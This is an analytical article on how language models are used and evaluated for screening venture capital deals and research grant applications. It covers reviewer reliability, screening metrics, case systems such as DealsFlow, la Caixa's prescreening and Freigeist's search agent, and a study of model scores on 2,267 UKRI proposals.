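# Language models as gatekeepers in venture capital and grant allocation

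## How venture capital and research grants choose among applicants

Venture capital firms and research funders both give money to a small share of applicants. A venture capital firm pools money from large investors, such as pension funds, and buys stakes in young companies, hoping to sell them later for far more than it paid. A research funder, usually a government agency or a charity, pays for scientific projects and does not expect the money back. Both have long relied on people to read applications, but some now give part of the reading to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can score a business plan or research proposal. Firms and funders mostly use them for screening, the first pass that determines which applications get fuller attention.

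### Venture capital

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The process they describe starts with sourcing, or finding companies to consider. More than 30% of deals came through professional contacts, almost 30% from the investors' own searches, 20% through other investors and 8% through companies the firm already partly owned. Only 10% came from a company's managers contacting the firm, although these unsolicited applications would give a language model the most to read.

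Next, one member of the firm looks at the company and decides whether it deserves a meeting. If the meeting goes well, that person takes the company to the firm's partners. The firm then does due diligence, which involves calling references, studying the industry and comparing the company with its rivals. If the company passes, the firm offers it a term sheet, a summary of the conditions on which the firm would invest. For every investment they completed, the firms in the survey considered an average of 101 companies, met the managers of 28, brought 10 to the partners, did due diligence on 4.8 and offered term sheets to 1.7.

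73 of the 101 companies drop out before anyone at the firm has met them. The careful work comes late, with an average of 118 hours of due diligence and ten reference calls per deal. Judgement is fairly informal at every stage. In the survey, 44% of respondents said they often make investment decisions on gut feeling, and only 11% said they analyse their past investments quantitatively.

Most of these investments disappoint, as the firms expect. They are looking for a few very large returns. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, gives a simplified example of 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the money, ten return five times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. CFA Institute puts the total proceeds at $260 million, but its listed returns add up to $217 million. On the lower figure, the best five companies return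 $122 million. The other 95 return $95 million on $95 million invested, so a screen that rejected only the best five would have eliminated the entire profit.

### Research grants

A grant competition usually begins with a published call that sets out who may apply and what the funder wants. Staff check each application against the eligibility rules. Outside reviewers, normally researchers in the field, then score the eligible ones. Three of the four Norwegian funders in one recent study ask for scores on excellence, impact and implementation. A panel discusses the scores, and the funder makes the awards.

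Grant programs differ a good deal in how they review applications. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists known as study sections score the applications, and the agency's leadership uses those scores to inform later decisions (Pier et al., 2017). For the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a few experts, almost always three, scored each proposal separately and then met to agree on a joint assessment of that proposal alone, with no common panel.

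Some funders add a step called triage, which removes the applications judged weakest before expert review. The Spanish foundation la Caixa has used language models for this step. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is testing desk rejection from October 2026, in which its own staff turn down applications without outside review.

Grant funders want work of scientific or public value, which no single number can measure. A good project might produce a cure, a dataset that others use for decades, or a well-run trial showing that a treatment does not work. Funders also do not need one project to pay for all the others, so missing a good proposal is a loss but does not ruin the programme the way missing a few good companies can ruin a venture fund.

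### How well people choose

Reviewers who read the same proposal often give it quite different scores. Researchers usually measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from other things, such as who reviewed them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found values between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review.

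Averaging several reviews of an application makes its score more reliable. If one review has reliability *r*, the mean of *J* independent reviews has reliability *Jr* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*). At the Norwegian Cancer Society, where *r* was 0.29 and an application got 4.7 reviews on average, the formula gives about 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, would take eight reviewers per application there and 14 at another of the funders, the Foundation Dam, and few funders could find that many.

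Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, modeled how the reliability of reviews affects which applications are funded. They assumed that every application has a true quality and that each review measures it with random error. Using the NIH's figures for 2014 to 2016 (a single-review reliability of 0.34, about 2.8 reviewers per application and 18% of applications funded), they estimated that about 40% of the funded applications were not in the true top 18%. Out of 1,000 applications, the agency would fund 180, and roughly 71 of those would displace better ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers are trying to measure the right thing.

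In the Norwegian data, reviewers' consistent harshness or leniency explained only 3.1% of the variance in disagreement. Reviews by hand-picked specialists showed about 15% more disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues, who do not regard all disagreement as a fault, suggest that experts may notice more points on which informed people can differ.

A low reliability figure can also mislead. The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability of the four funders, but its reviewers differed the least, scoring on average about half a point from the mean on a seven-point scale. Its applications all received similar scores, so even small gaps between reviewers outweighed the differences between applications. *When zero may not be zero* makes the same point about a mock NIH review that found no agreement between reviewers but used only top-quality proposals.

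Reviewers seem to be better at spotting weak applications than at ranking strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82% of the time on whether a poorer application was good enough to fund, but only 33 to 35% of the time for top-scoring applications. Chance may explain part of that gap, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one. But the gap also fits the general view, reported in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, that peer review can separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones but may not be able to pick the most productive of the sound ones. If so, triage is easier than a full ranking for both human and machine reviewers.

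The usual baseline for venture capital is how investments turn out. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, tracked US venture capitalists from 1996 to 2025. Of those who had made any investment, only 38% had even one success, and 5% accounted for about 90% of all net profits. Their estimates imply that roughly 15% of individual investments succeeded, even though these companies had already passed every stage of selection.

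### Why funders want to automate

The Research on Research Institute, which studies how science funding works, gathered figures from 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to the institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. If both figures cover the same funders, applications rose by about a third in 2025 alone. Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

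Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, think generative AI is responsible for a significant part of the increase, though they concede that they cannot yet establish the link. They also found that the share of applications falling below the quality threshold for further consideration dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). This is a problem for triage, which works best when there are many plainly weak applications to remove.

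UKRI's award rate, the share of assessed applications that win funding, has fallen too, from 36% in 2017–18 to 19% in 2024–25 (UKRI, 2025). A later UKRI release, covering the years to March 2026, gives a rate of 21% for 2024–25. It excludes ineligible applications to UKRI's business arm, Innovate UK, and separately counts programmes that UKRI runs for other bodies.

| UKRI series | Financial year | Applications assessed | Awards | Award rate by number |
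|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2025 | 2017–18 | 15,436 | 5,522 | 36% |
| Published 2025 | 2024–25 | 30,550 | 5,667 | 19% |
| Revised, to March 2026 | 2023–24 | 28,177 | 7,606 | 27% |
| Revised, to March 2026 | 2025–26 | 19,082 | 3,567 | 19% |

In the older series, applications doubled while the number of awards stayed about the same, which is consistent with a surge in applications lowering the award rate. The recent drop in the award rate occurred because UKRI cut the number of awards by more than half between 2023–24 and 2025–26, while the number of applications assessed fell by about a third. UKRI had paused some funding opportunities and committed less money up front. Faster screening would save reviewers' time in a year like that, but it would not increase the number of awards.

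UKRI wants to halve grant processing time by 2031. Besides desk rejection by staff, it plans a retrospective trial comparing an AI system's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. The trial would use up to 2,000 proposals, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

Venture firms have a simpler motive for using language models, which is to save time finding deals. The average firm in the survey by Gompers and colleagues had 14 employees, five of them senior investors, and its investors spent 22 hours of a 55-hour week on networking and finding deals. A model that reads everything costs little compared with that time, and might let a small firm consider companies that none of its contacts has mentioned.

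### How to score a screen

Suppose 1,000 startups apply to a fund and 20 of them will succeed. The base rate, the share of all applicants who succeed, is 2%. Accuracy is a useless measure at such a low base rate because a model that rejected every applicant would be right 98% of the time.

Precision is the share of the model's picks that succeed. If the model picks 50 of the startups and 10 of them succeed, its precision is 20%, ten times the base rate.

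Recall is the share of all successes that the model picks. Here it picked 10 of the 20, so its recall is 50%. The other 10 are false rejections. A fund that depends on a handful of companies for its returns should care most about recall. It can usually raise recall by letting more applicants through, but this lowers precision and leaves more applications to read.

When a model ranks proposals instead of sorting them into yes and no, researchers often report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation between two rankings. For *n* items without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. If experts rank five proposals and a model swaps only the bottom two, its rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A model that swaps only the top two also gets 0.9. If there is money for only one award, the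 experts' first choice wins under the first model's ranking but not under the second's. A high rank correlation therefore does not show that a model is reliable near the funding line.

### The outcomes nobody sees

In practice, a funder learns whether applicants succeed only for those it backed, but the calculations above assume this is known for every applicant. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* is a typical example. It covered 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences but could track papers and citations only for the 227 that won funding, because the other 1,836 had no funded project to follow.

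Recall is much harder for a funder to measure than precision. A funder that picks 50 of 1,000 applicants can calculate its precision by waiting a few years and counting the successes among the 50. To calculate recall, it also needs the number of successes among the 950 it turned down, which it does not have. If 10 of its picks succeeded, its recall would be 50% if 10 of the rejected applicants also succeeded, but 10% if 90 did.

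Venture investors can learn slightly more than grant funders about what happens to the applicants they reject. A company that one firm rejects can raise money from another, and if it later goes public, the first firm will hear about it. Failures are harder to trace. In a survey of research on private equity returns, Korteweg notes that outcomes are often missing for failed investments, so a dataset of startups can easily make success look more common than it is.

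Funding also affects whether a startup succeeds. Gompers and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of venture returns come from finding and selecting companies and about 40% from the investors' later help. A startup that failed after being rejected might have done well with the money and advice, so its failure does not prove that the rejection was right.

Grants pose a further difficulty because nobody has settled what counts as success. Bartoš and Martinková point out that the outcome often lies too far in the future or that people cannot agree on how to measure it. Researchers therefore tend to compare a model's scores with those of human reviewers instead. As *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) observes, weak agreement among the reviewers limits how closely any outside system can match them. If reviewers' errors are random, the highest possible correlation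 with their average score is the square root of that score's reliability. Where the reliability is 0.50, as at the Foundation Dam, even a model that scored every proposal's true quality perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.71.

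## How a language-model screening system works

A language model in a screening system may do up to five jobs: summarise an application, check its eligibility, score it, rank it against others, and reject it. "AI screening" can mean any of these jobs, which carry quite different risks.

A summary leaves the decision to whoever reads it, although that person may never find out what the model omitted. An eligibility check compares the application with a rule, such as a page limit, and staff can usually confirm the answer in a minute. Scoring is harder to check because experts often disagree about merit. Ranking puts the scores in order, so an applicant's place depends on who else applied. Only rejection ends an application, but a funder can automate rejection without meaning to. If staff have time to read only the 200 applications a model ranked highest, the model has in practice rejected all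 the others.

Research funders differ on how reviewers may use AI. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, forbids its reviewers to use AI for any assessment of a proposal's merit. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), also forbid them to read an AI summary in place of the full text, even if the model runs on their own computer. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *AI guidelines for reviewers* allow AI as a support so long as it does not replace the reviewer's own judgement. DORA, an initiative to improve how institutions assess research, reports that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it for administrative matching, such as pairing applications with assessors.

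### One pitch deck, step by step

Sapphire Capital Partners, a British early-stage fund manager, runs a system called DealsFlow on the applications it receives. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes the system in enough detail to follow a single application all the way through.

An analyst uploads a pitch deck, the slide presentation that founders use to introduce a company. Ordinary software extracts the text from the PDF but misses anything that exists only as an image, such as a revenue chart. A language model then uses the text to fill in a profile of the company, including its sector, stage, founders and the amount of money it wants.

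Next, the system gathers outside evidence by looking up the company in Companies House, the UK's company register, and running up to ten web searches on the founders, competitors, customers and market. The searches follow fixed templates and finish before scoring starts, so the model cannot change which evidence it receives during scoring. The system also stores the list of sources so an analyst can later check what the score was based on.

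The fund's criteria are in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with the deck and the evidence. The prompt names six categories, defines each in a line, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. A score of 75 or more means clearly strong, 55 to 74 means credible with open questions, 35 to 54 means weak, and anything lower means poor or incoherent. The model does not produce the overall score. Ordinary code calculates it as a weighted average, using weights that the fund's investment committee agreed:

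*S* = [vision + 2 × founders + 1.5 × (market + financials + traction + differentiation)] / 9

"Traction" means evidence of real demand, such as paying customers, and "differentiation" means whatever sets the company apart from its rivals.

Two further steps can only lower the score. The first caps scores for market, financials, traction and differentiation, the four categories in which outside evidence ought to exist. If only the deck supports a high score in one of them, the code cuts that score to 78 for an early-stage company, 70 if the stage is unknown and 60 for a more mature company. In the second step, which Tang and Carson call the sceptic, the same model looks for contradictions and implausible claims. The code ignores any increase the model proposes and limits each cut to 20 points.

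Suppose an early-stage company scores 80 for vision, 85 for founders, 90 for market, 70 for financials, 85 for traction and 80 for differentiation. Its overall score is 81.9. If the searches support only the market score, the ceiling lowers traction and differentiation to 78 and the total to 80.4. The sceptic then finds that a customer named in the deck has only signed up for a free trial, and proposes a traction score of 50. The code lets the score drop only to 58, which brings the total to 77.1.

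The rules had fairly small effects when Tang and Carson ran the system on 142 of the fund's past investments. The ceiling changed the overall scores of 69 companies, and the sceptic changed those of 135. Across all 142, the ceiling lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points and the sceptic by another three. The ceiling depends on the model's evidence labels, which the model sometimes gets wrong. When two analysts checked 20 reports on new applications, they could not confirm six of the 48 labels indicating outside support, and they found outside support for seven of the 32 categories that the model had marked as having none.

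A fund can set a score below which DealsFlow rejects applications automatically, but only a person can approve one. Requiring human approval protects the fund from investing in a bad company based on a model's score alone, but it does not prevent false rejections, which cost a venture fund more and are harder to notice. Tang and Carson recommend that users sample and review the automatic rejections.

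Analysts still have to check the reports on applications that pass the automatic cut-off. Tang and Carson timed two analysts on the 20 new applications, with one assessing each application by hand and the other using DealsFlow. The average time was 44.7 minutes by hand and 18.9 minutes with DealsFlow, a difference that would save a fund with 1,000 applications about 430 hours. Half of the time with DealsFlow went on checking sources and correcting errors. The cited sources fully supported 84% of 240 claims, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the analysts found nine important issues missing from the reports. Analysts would not do any of this checking for an application below the cut-off.

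Both analysts work with the fund manager, and the test did not compare the quality of their final assessments with and without the system. The test is decent evidence that DealsFlow saves time, but it provides little evidence about whether the fund makes better decisions with it.

### Repeated runs and cut-offs

The same model can give the same application different scores on different runs, partly because its word choice is somewhat random and partly because small changes in a prompt can shift its answers. Tang and Carson scored each deck only once per configuration, so they did not measure this variation. A common remedy is to run the model several times and average the scores. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) averaged ten scores from varied prompts for each of 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, then converted the averages to ranks.

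If the errors in *k* runs are independent, averaging divides their standard deviation by √*k*. For example, if a single score typically strays six points from the model's long-run average, the mean of ten runs would stray by only 6/√10, or about 1.9 points. Averaging also breaks ties, which helps if a model gives half the proposals the same whole number. A model may also score far more generously than human reviewers or use only a small part of the scale. Converting scores to ranks removes these differences by keeping only the order of the proposals.

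Averaging scores across runs does not correct an error that occurs on every run. If a model consistently overrates fluent writing, averaging ten runs will give a fluently written application a stable score that is still too high.

Someone then has to choose a cut-off, either a fixed score or a fixed number of applications. A fixed number keeps the workload predictable, but a smaller share of applications gets through as more people apply. Suppose a funder reads the top 200 of 1,000 applications. If applications grow by 57%, as they did over three years at the funders in the Research on Research Institute's survey, those 200 make up 13% of applications instead of 20%. With a fixed score, the funder has more applications to read as more people apply. The cut-off score may also need to change when the funder switches to a newer model, because a 60 from one model may not mean the same as a 60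 from another.

### Learning the criteria from past decisions

DealsFlow's prompt states what the fund is looking for. A system can also learn its criteria from earlier decisions. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona does this in its main biomedical programme, which offers three-year grants of up to €1 million in Spain and Portugal. About 200 remote reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and roughly 80 proposals go on to interviews. The foundation uses models to try to identify weak proposals before the remote reviewers receive them.

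*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of such a system, written by people who run or built it. The system uses three fairly small language models from the BERT family, which sort text into categories rather than write replies as a chatbot does. The first two are BioLinkBERT and BioELECTRA, both already trained on biomedical text. The third is a second copy of BioLinkBERT with an adapter, a set of small added layers that training can adjust while the rest of the model stays fixed.

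The foundation trained all three models on the complete scientific texts of past proposals, without personal or institutional details, and on the scores that reviewers had given them. Each model learned to predict from a proposal's text whether it belonged to the bottom, middle or top class. For the 2023 round, the bottom class had scores below 5.54, the middle class from 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class above 6.19. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes the training material as successful applications, but the foundation's own account is more plausible, because a model needs examples of weak proposals to learn to recognize the bottom class.

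These models learn which features of the text were associated with high or low scores in the past, without being given a definition of a good hypothesis or a sound method. The foundation warned its human checkers that a proposal very unlike earlier ones might be flagged even if it was good.

To find out which parts of a proposal affect the result, the foundation runs the models again on each section alone, and on the full text with one section missing. In one example, the predicted quality went up when the section on ethical and social issues was removed. A checker might use this to decide where to look, but couldn't learn from it what was wrong with the section. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard the difficulty of explaining results as the system's main limitation.

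The approach also needs a lot of consistent data. The foundation could not use it for its innovation programme because there were too few past proposals, and their structure and the evaluation criteria had varied too much.

#### How the models vote

The system flags a proposal only when all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial, this rule flagged 116 of 546 proposals. A majority vote would have flagged 160, and a rule that needed only one model would have flagged 216.

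Unanimity would be strong protection if the models made their mistakes independently. If each had a 20% chance of misjudging a particular good proposal, all three would do so only 0.8% of the time. But these models learned from the same proposals and scores, and two of them share a base model, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. In the trial, each model put about 30% of the proposals in the bottom class on average. If they had chosen at random, all three would have agreed on about 15 proposals, but they agreed on 116. Some of that agreement must come from real differences in quality and some may come from shared errors, but the vote counts alone aren't enough to separate the two.

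Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at every flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes back into the pool for full review. In one UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, by contrast, AI removed half of the applications before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), and the organiser, CRANE, has since promised to look at all of them again.

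#### What the numbers show

The foundation described two rounds in its own paper, and Nature reported the 2025 figures. The 2022 trial ran alongside the normal process and did not affect any applicant.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Reinstated by people | Removed | Share of flags reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
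| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |

In 2025 the two checkers reversed 46 of 122 flags, or 38%. They reinstate a proposal whenever either of them has a doubt, so this figure is not an error rate. None of the 30 reinstated proposals from 2022 reached the interviews, and only one of the 35 from 2023 did, without winning a grant. At roughly the programme's normal success rate of 6%, 65 ordinary proposals would have produced about four winners.

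The foundation sent the other 638 applications from 2025 to specialists and funded 34 of them, or 5.3%. If the 76 removed proposals had been as good as the rest, about four of them (76 × 34/638) would have won a grant. The foundation would still have spent its money, so the harm would be that about four grants went to slightly weaker proposals.

If the models and checkers had removed proposals at random in 2025, one would expect them to have removed four winners. The 2022 trial suggests that they do better, because the foundation could see what happened to the 86 proposals it would have removed. One of them won a grant, compared with about five expected from random removal. At the trial's rate, the 2025 screening would have removed about one winner. This evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from almost zero to about 6%, and the upper end is no better than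 chance. The winning project in the trial was unlike those the programme usually funds, and both human checkers had agreed with the models that it should be removed.

The savings are also modest. Removing 76 applications reduced the number sent to reviewers by about 11%. If each proposal gets three remote reviews, as the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 guide to a different health call specifies, the screening avoided 228 full reviews but required 244 quicker checks of flagged proposals. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much quicker the checks are. Some of the people who did the checks in the trial doubted it was worthwhile and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening. The foundation objected that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature and that a draw at that point could fund some of them.

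Retraining may become a problem. The foundation plans to update the models every year with data from the latest round, but the proposals that the system removes never receive a review score. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to count them as examples of the bottom group, with experts checking the data. If the system removed a good proposal by mistake and the experts missed it, the next version would be trained to make the same mistake.

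### Searching for companies instead of waiting for them

Grant funders mostly choose among applicants, but venture firms find many of their companies by searching for them, and a language model can help with the search. In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues studied such a system at Freigeist Capital, a German firm that invests in early-stage technology companies. Their data covered all 61,814 companies that Freigeist evaluated from 2018 to 2023.

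The system first copies the text of a company's website, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo summarizes it in five to seven sentences. The system then converts the summary into an embedding, which is a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. An investor can then type a request in plain language, such as one for companies that funded themselves for the first few years and have begun to hire. An agent, which is a language model that can plan steps and use other software, translates the request into a database query, compares embeddings, looks up outside information if needed, and returns a list of companies.

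Freigeist's people still decide what sort of company they want, and the agent finds companies that fit. Even a brilliant company outside the chosen theme would not appear on the list. The selection also depends on a few sentences taken from each company's own website.

#### Time and cost

Vismara and colleagues found that the agent averaged 13.4 seconds per search over 67 searches, which they calculated was 537 times as fast as a human analyst. They measured the agent's time but assumed the analyst would need two hours: ten minutes for an initial look, 90 for a preliminary analysis and 20 for further quick assessments. The cost comparison has the same weakness, because it sets 6.9 cents per search against $70 for those assumed two hours at $35 an hour.

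The paper is also inconsistent about the two hours, describing them in one place as the time to review a single company and in another as the time to complete a whole search. No analyst could read the entire database in two hours. Even at two minutes per company, about the fastest that investors rejected proposals in earlier research, 61,814 companies would take about 2,060 hours. An analyst would filter the database with ordinary software before reading anything, so a timed comparison with an analyst working that way would be more useful. The agent is surely much faster, but the figure of 537 is not a reliable measure of the difference.

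#### The quality of the selections

The paper's claim that the agent matches human quality is about how neatly it groups companies. The researchers asked the agent and four Freigeist analysts to pick companies for given industries, then measured how closely the companies in each group resembled one another. One measure was the silhouette score. For each company, it is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to the others in its own group and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score close to 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score around 0 means that the groups overlap.

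| Selection | Silhouette score | Calinski-Harabasz index |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | −0.03 | 1.0 |
| Human analysts | 0.37 | 8.4 |
| Agent, three distinct groups | 0.35 | 14.3 |
| Agent, six groups (mean method) | 0.14 | 15.5 |

The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and higher values are better. The agent scored 70% higher than the analysts on this index and slightly lower on the silhouette score, at least with three groups.

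These results do not show that the agent picks better investments. A firm could sort every robotics company correctly into one group and still not know which will survive. Two junior analysts, with 14 and 16 months' experience, scored almost the same as two senior colleagues with four and eight years (0.367 against 0.373), which suggests that the measures do not detect much investing skill. The measures may also favour the agent, which selects companies by the similarity of their embeddings. If the researchers measured distances with the same embeddings, they were scoring the agent on the same similarity it uses to select companies.

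Vismara and colleagues avoided using business success as their main measure because venture money itself makes companies more likely to succeed. They separately checked how 9,911 companies that Freigeist screened in late 2023 had fared by April 2025. After adjusting for size, industry and country, the agent's picks had about 1.5 times the odds of raising money, and the human analysts' picks had about twice the odds. The agent looked better on survival, with 1.9 times the odds against 1.2 for the analysts, though the evidence for the analysts' figure was weak.

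The funding result is more informative than the survival result, because "survival" meant only that the company's website responded to an automated request, and a dead company's site can stay online for years. The funding result could still overstate how well the humans chose, since some of the money may have come from Freigeist itself. It suggests that the agent's selections gave some indication of which companies other investors would want.

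Freigeist still uses the system. A staff member told the researchers that it filters out 70% of startups as a poor fit for the firm's investment themes and has replaced the interns who used to do the first sort. One of the paper's authors works at the firm.

Imperial College London has also tried searching for researchers who have not applied. *AI enters the grant game, picking winners* describes how a researcher named Sadler received an unexpected email from the university's Climate Solutions Catalyst team. She was unsure at first what it was, but she met the team, found that the offer was genuine and accepted it. Some researchers told the magazine that such tools could reach people who hesitate to commercialise their work. Others worried about bias and confidentiality. Unlike applicants turned down in ordinary screening, people the tool overlooks have no rejection to question.

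### Arguing for and against a startup

DIALECTIC divides the work among several agents and has them build cases for and against investing. Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) modelled it on investment committee debates, which firms seldom have time for during screening.

The system begins with four questions about the company's fit with the fund, its team, its product and its market. One agent breaks each question into a tree of smaller ones suited to the industry. Another answers the most specific questions using company data and web searches, then combines those answers to address the broader ones. The result is a collection of facts about the startup.

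From these facts the system generates five arguments for investing and five against. A critic attacks each argument, an evaluator scores how convincing it is on 14 criteria, and a refiner rewrites it. The system keeps the strongest arguments and repeats the process. The best-performing version did this twice and ended with four arguments on each side. All the agents run on the same model, GPT-5-mini, so the debate does not bring in independent opinions the way a committee of different people might.

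The final score is the total for the surviving arguments in favour, minus the total for those against, plus a threshold that the investor sets. If the arguments in favour total 200 and those against total 188, the difference is 12. An investor who wants a safety margin of 20 would set the threshold at −20, so the final score would be −8 and the system would recommend against investing. Without a threshold, a firm can rank the startups by score and review as many from the top as it has time for.

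Bae and colleagues tested different numbers of rounds of criticism and rewriting on 129 startups. The ranking improved up to two rounds, then got worse from the third onwards, even though the evaluator's scores for the arguments kept rising. The researchers suspect that the extra rounds added repetition or drifted from the evidence. Anyone who adds more debate to a system like this should check the results against outcomes, because the system's own quality scores did not reflect the decline.

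The test data also show how hard these systems are to evaluate. The researchers started with 3,441 companies on the watchlists of five venture funds. They kept 259 after removing companies if they could not match the records or establish what investors could have known at the time. The funds had invested in six of the 259, and two of those succeeded, so any comparison with the human investors is based on six investments.

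DIALECTIC and DealsFlow both add a second, critical review. DealsFlow's sceptic can only lower a score, on the assumption that founders exaggerate, while DIALECTIC criticises the arguments for and against a company equally hard. DIALECTIC's approach seems better suited to a first screen in venture capital, where false rejections are costly, though nobody has compared the two systems on the same applications.

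### How common these systems are

Published statements about these systems are incomplete. Sapphire and Freigeist use their systems on real companies. "la Caixa" kept its algorithm and two human checkers for the 2026 round of its biomedical programme, according to the call summary on the website fundsforNGOs. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, who work at the foundation, say it also uses AI to match proposals with reviewers and to help check the reviewers' reports.

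Several other organisations are still testing AI. MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs, is trying it on its own application process with researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere, according to Wagh and Hanna's *The future of grant making*. In Britain, UKRI has given about £200,000 to a project at the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute (KMi). KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes four possible roles for the model: triaging weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining other reviewers' opinions, and running as a set of specialist agents that each score one criterion. The team has both funded and unfunded applications, so it can at least compare the model's rejections with people's decisions.

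Much higher estimates of use circulate online. *Forty Percent of Major Funders Now Use AI to Screen Grant Applications* (Griffin, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to an analysis by OpenGrants. The article's publisher, a business in the AI grant-writing market, benefits if applicants believe that machines are reading their proposals. The figure refers to eligibility screening, so it does not strictly contradict DORA's report that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, but readers could easily think that AI is judging the merits of proposals in 40% of grant competitions.

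Vismara and colleagues cite a 2021 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI would be involved in 75% of venture investment decisions by 2025. "Involved" could mean that an associate asks a chatbot to summarise a pitch deck before a meeting, or that a fund automatically rejects every company scoring below 60.

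## How well language models rank grant proposals

Most tests of language models on grant proposals measure whether a model ranks the proposals in roughly the same order as expert reviewers did. The largest used real applications to two British funders. Smaller ones used old Swedish applications, requests for time at a physics laboratory, and proposals that researchers had deliberately weakened.

### A test on 2,267 British proposals

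Yusuf, Mike Thelwall and colleagues obtained proposals from four funding calls held in 2023, two run by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Both councils are part of UKRI, and the calls were open to any topic in their fields. Individual reviewers had scored each proposal from 1 to 6. Members of the panel that would later choose the winners had also scored the shortlisted proposals out of 10.

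UKRI kept the proposals on a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could not send them to a commercial service such as ChatGPT. They instead used six open-weight models, which a funder can download and run on its own machines: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. The largest was small by current standards, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

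UKRI also supplied only two parts of each proposal, the vision and the approach. The prompts still included questions about the team, ethics and costs, because the human reviewers had considered those too. The models could judge these only from hints in the approach section, so the results probably understate what the same models could do with a complete application.

Gemma 3 27B did best. Its scores, averaged over ten runs, were higher than the reviewers' and varied less than half as much, with most proposals getting close to 4.7 out of 6. Even so, their rank correlation with the reviewers' average score was positive, averaging 0.26 over the four calls. Five runs gave 0.24, so more runs would probably add little. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, which write out their reasoning before answering, did worse, although they were slow and got only five runs each.

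Two reviewers of the same proposal correlated at only 0.24 on average, and the model correlated with individual reviewers at only 0.19. The model's 0.26 is its correlation with the average of several reviews. Such an average is more reliable than a single review, so any scorer will tend to correlate better with it, and the 0.26 is not evidence that the model is as good as a reviewer.

If any two reviewers correlate at 0.24, a fourth reviewer should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.24 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.24)), or 0.34. The model's correlation with such an average was 0.26, which is somewhat worse than a single human reviewer's.

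| Call | Proposals | Model and one reviewer | Two reviewers | Model and one panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The gap is much wider for panel members. The model correlated with individual panellists at 0.14 on average, while panellists correlated with each other at 0.38. Some of the panellists' agreement comes from reading the same reviews before scoring. The panel also sees only shortlisted proposals, which are harder to rank because the weak ones have been removed, but the panellists ranked the same shortlist and still agreed with each other far more. In the first ESRC call, the model's correlations with two of the three sets of panel scores were close to zero (0.003 and 0.020).

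Yusuf and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of proposal pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the model's ranking matches the reviewers' on (1 + tau) / 2 of all pairs. Tau ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 across the calls, so the two would agree on 57% to 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The reviewers' averages also contain errors, so the model may rank the better proposal higher slightly more often than these percentages suggest.

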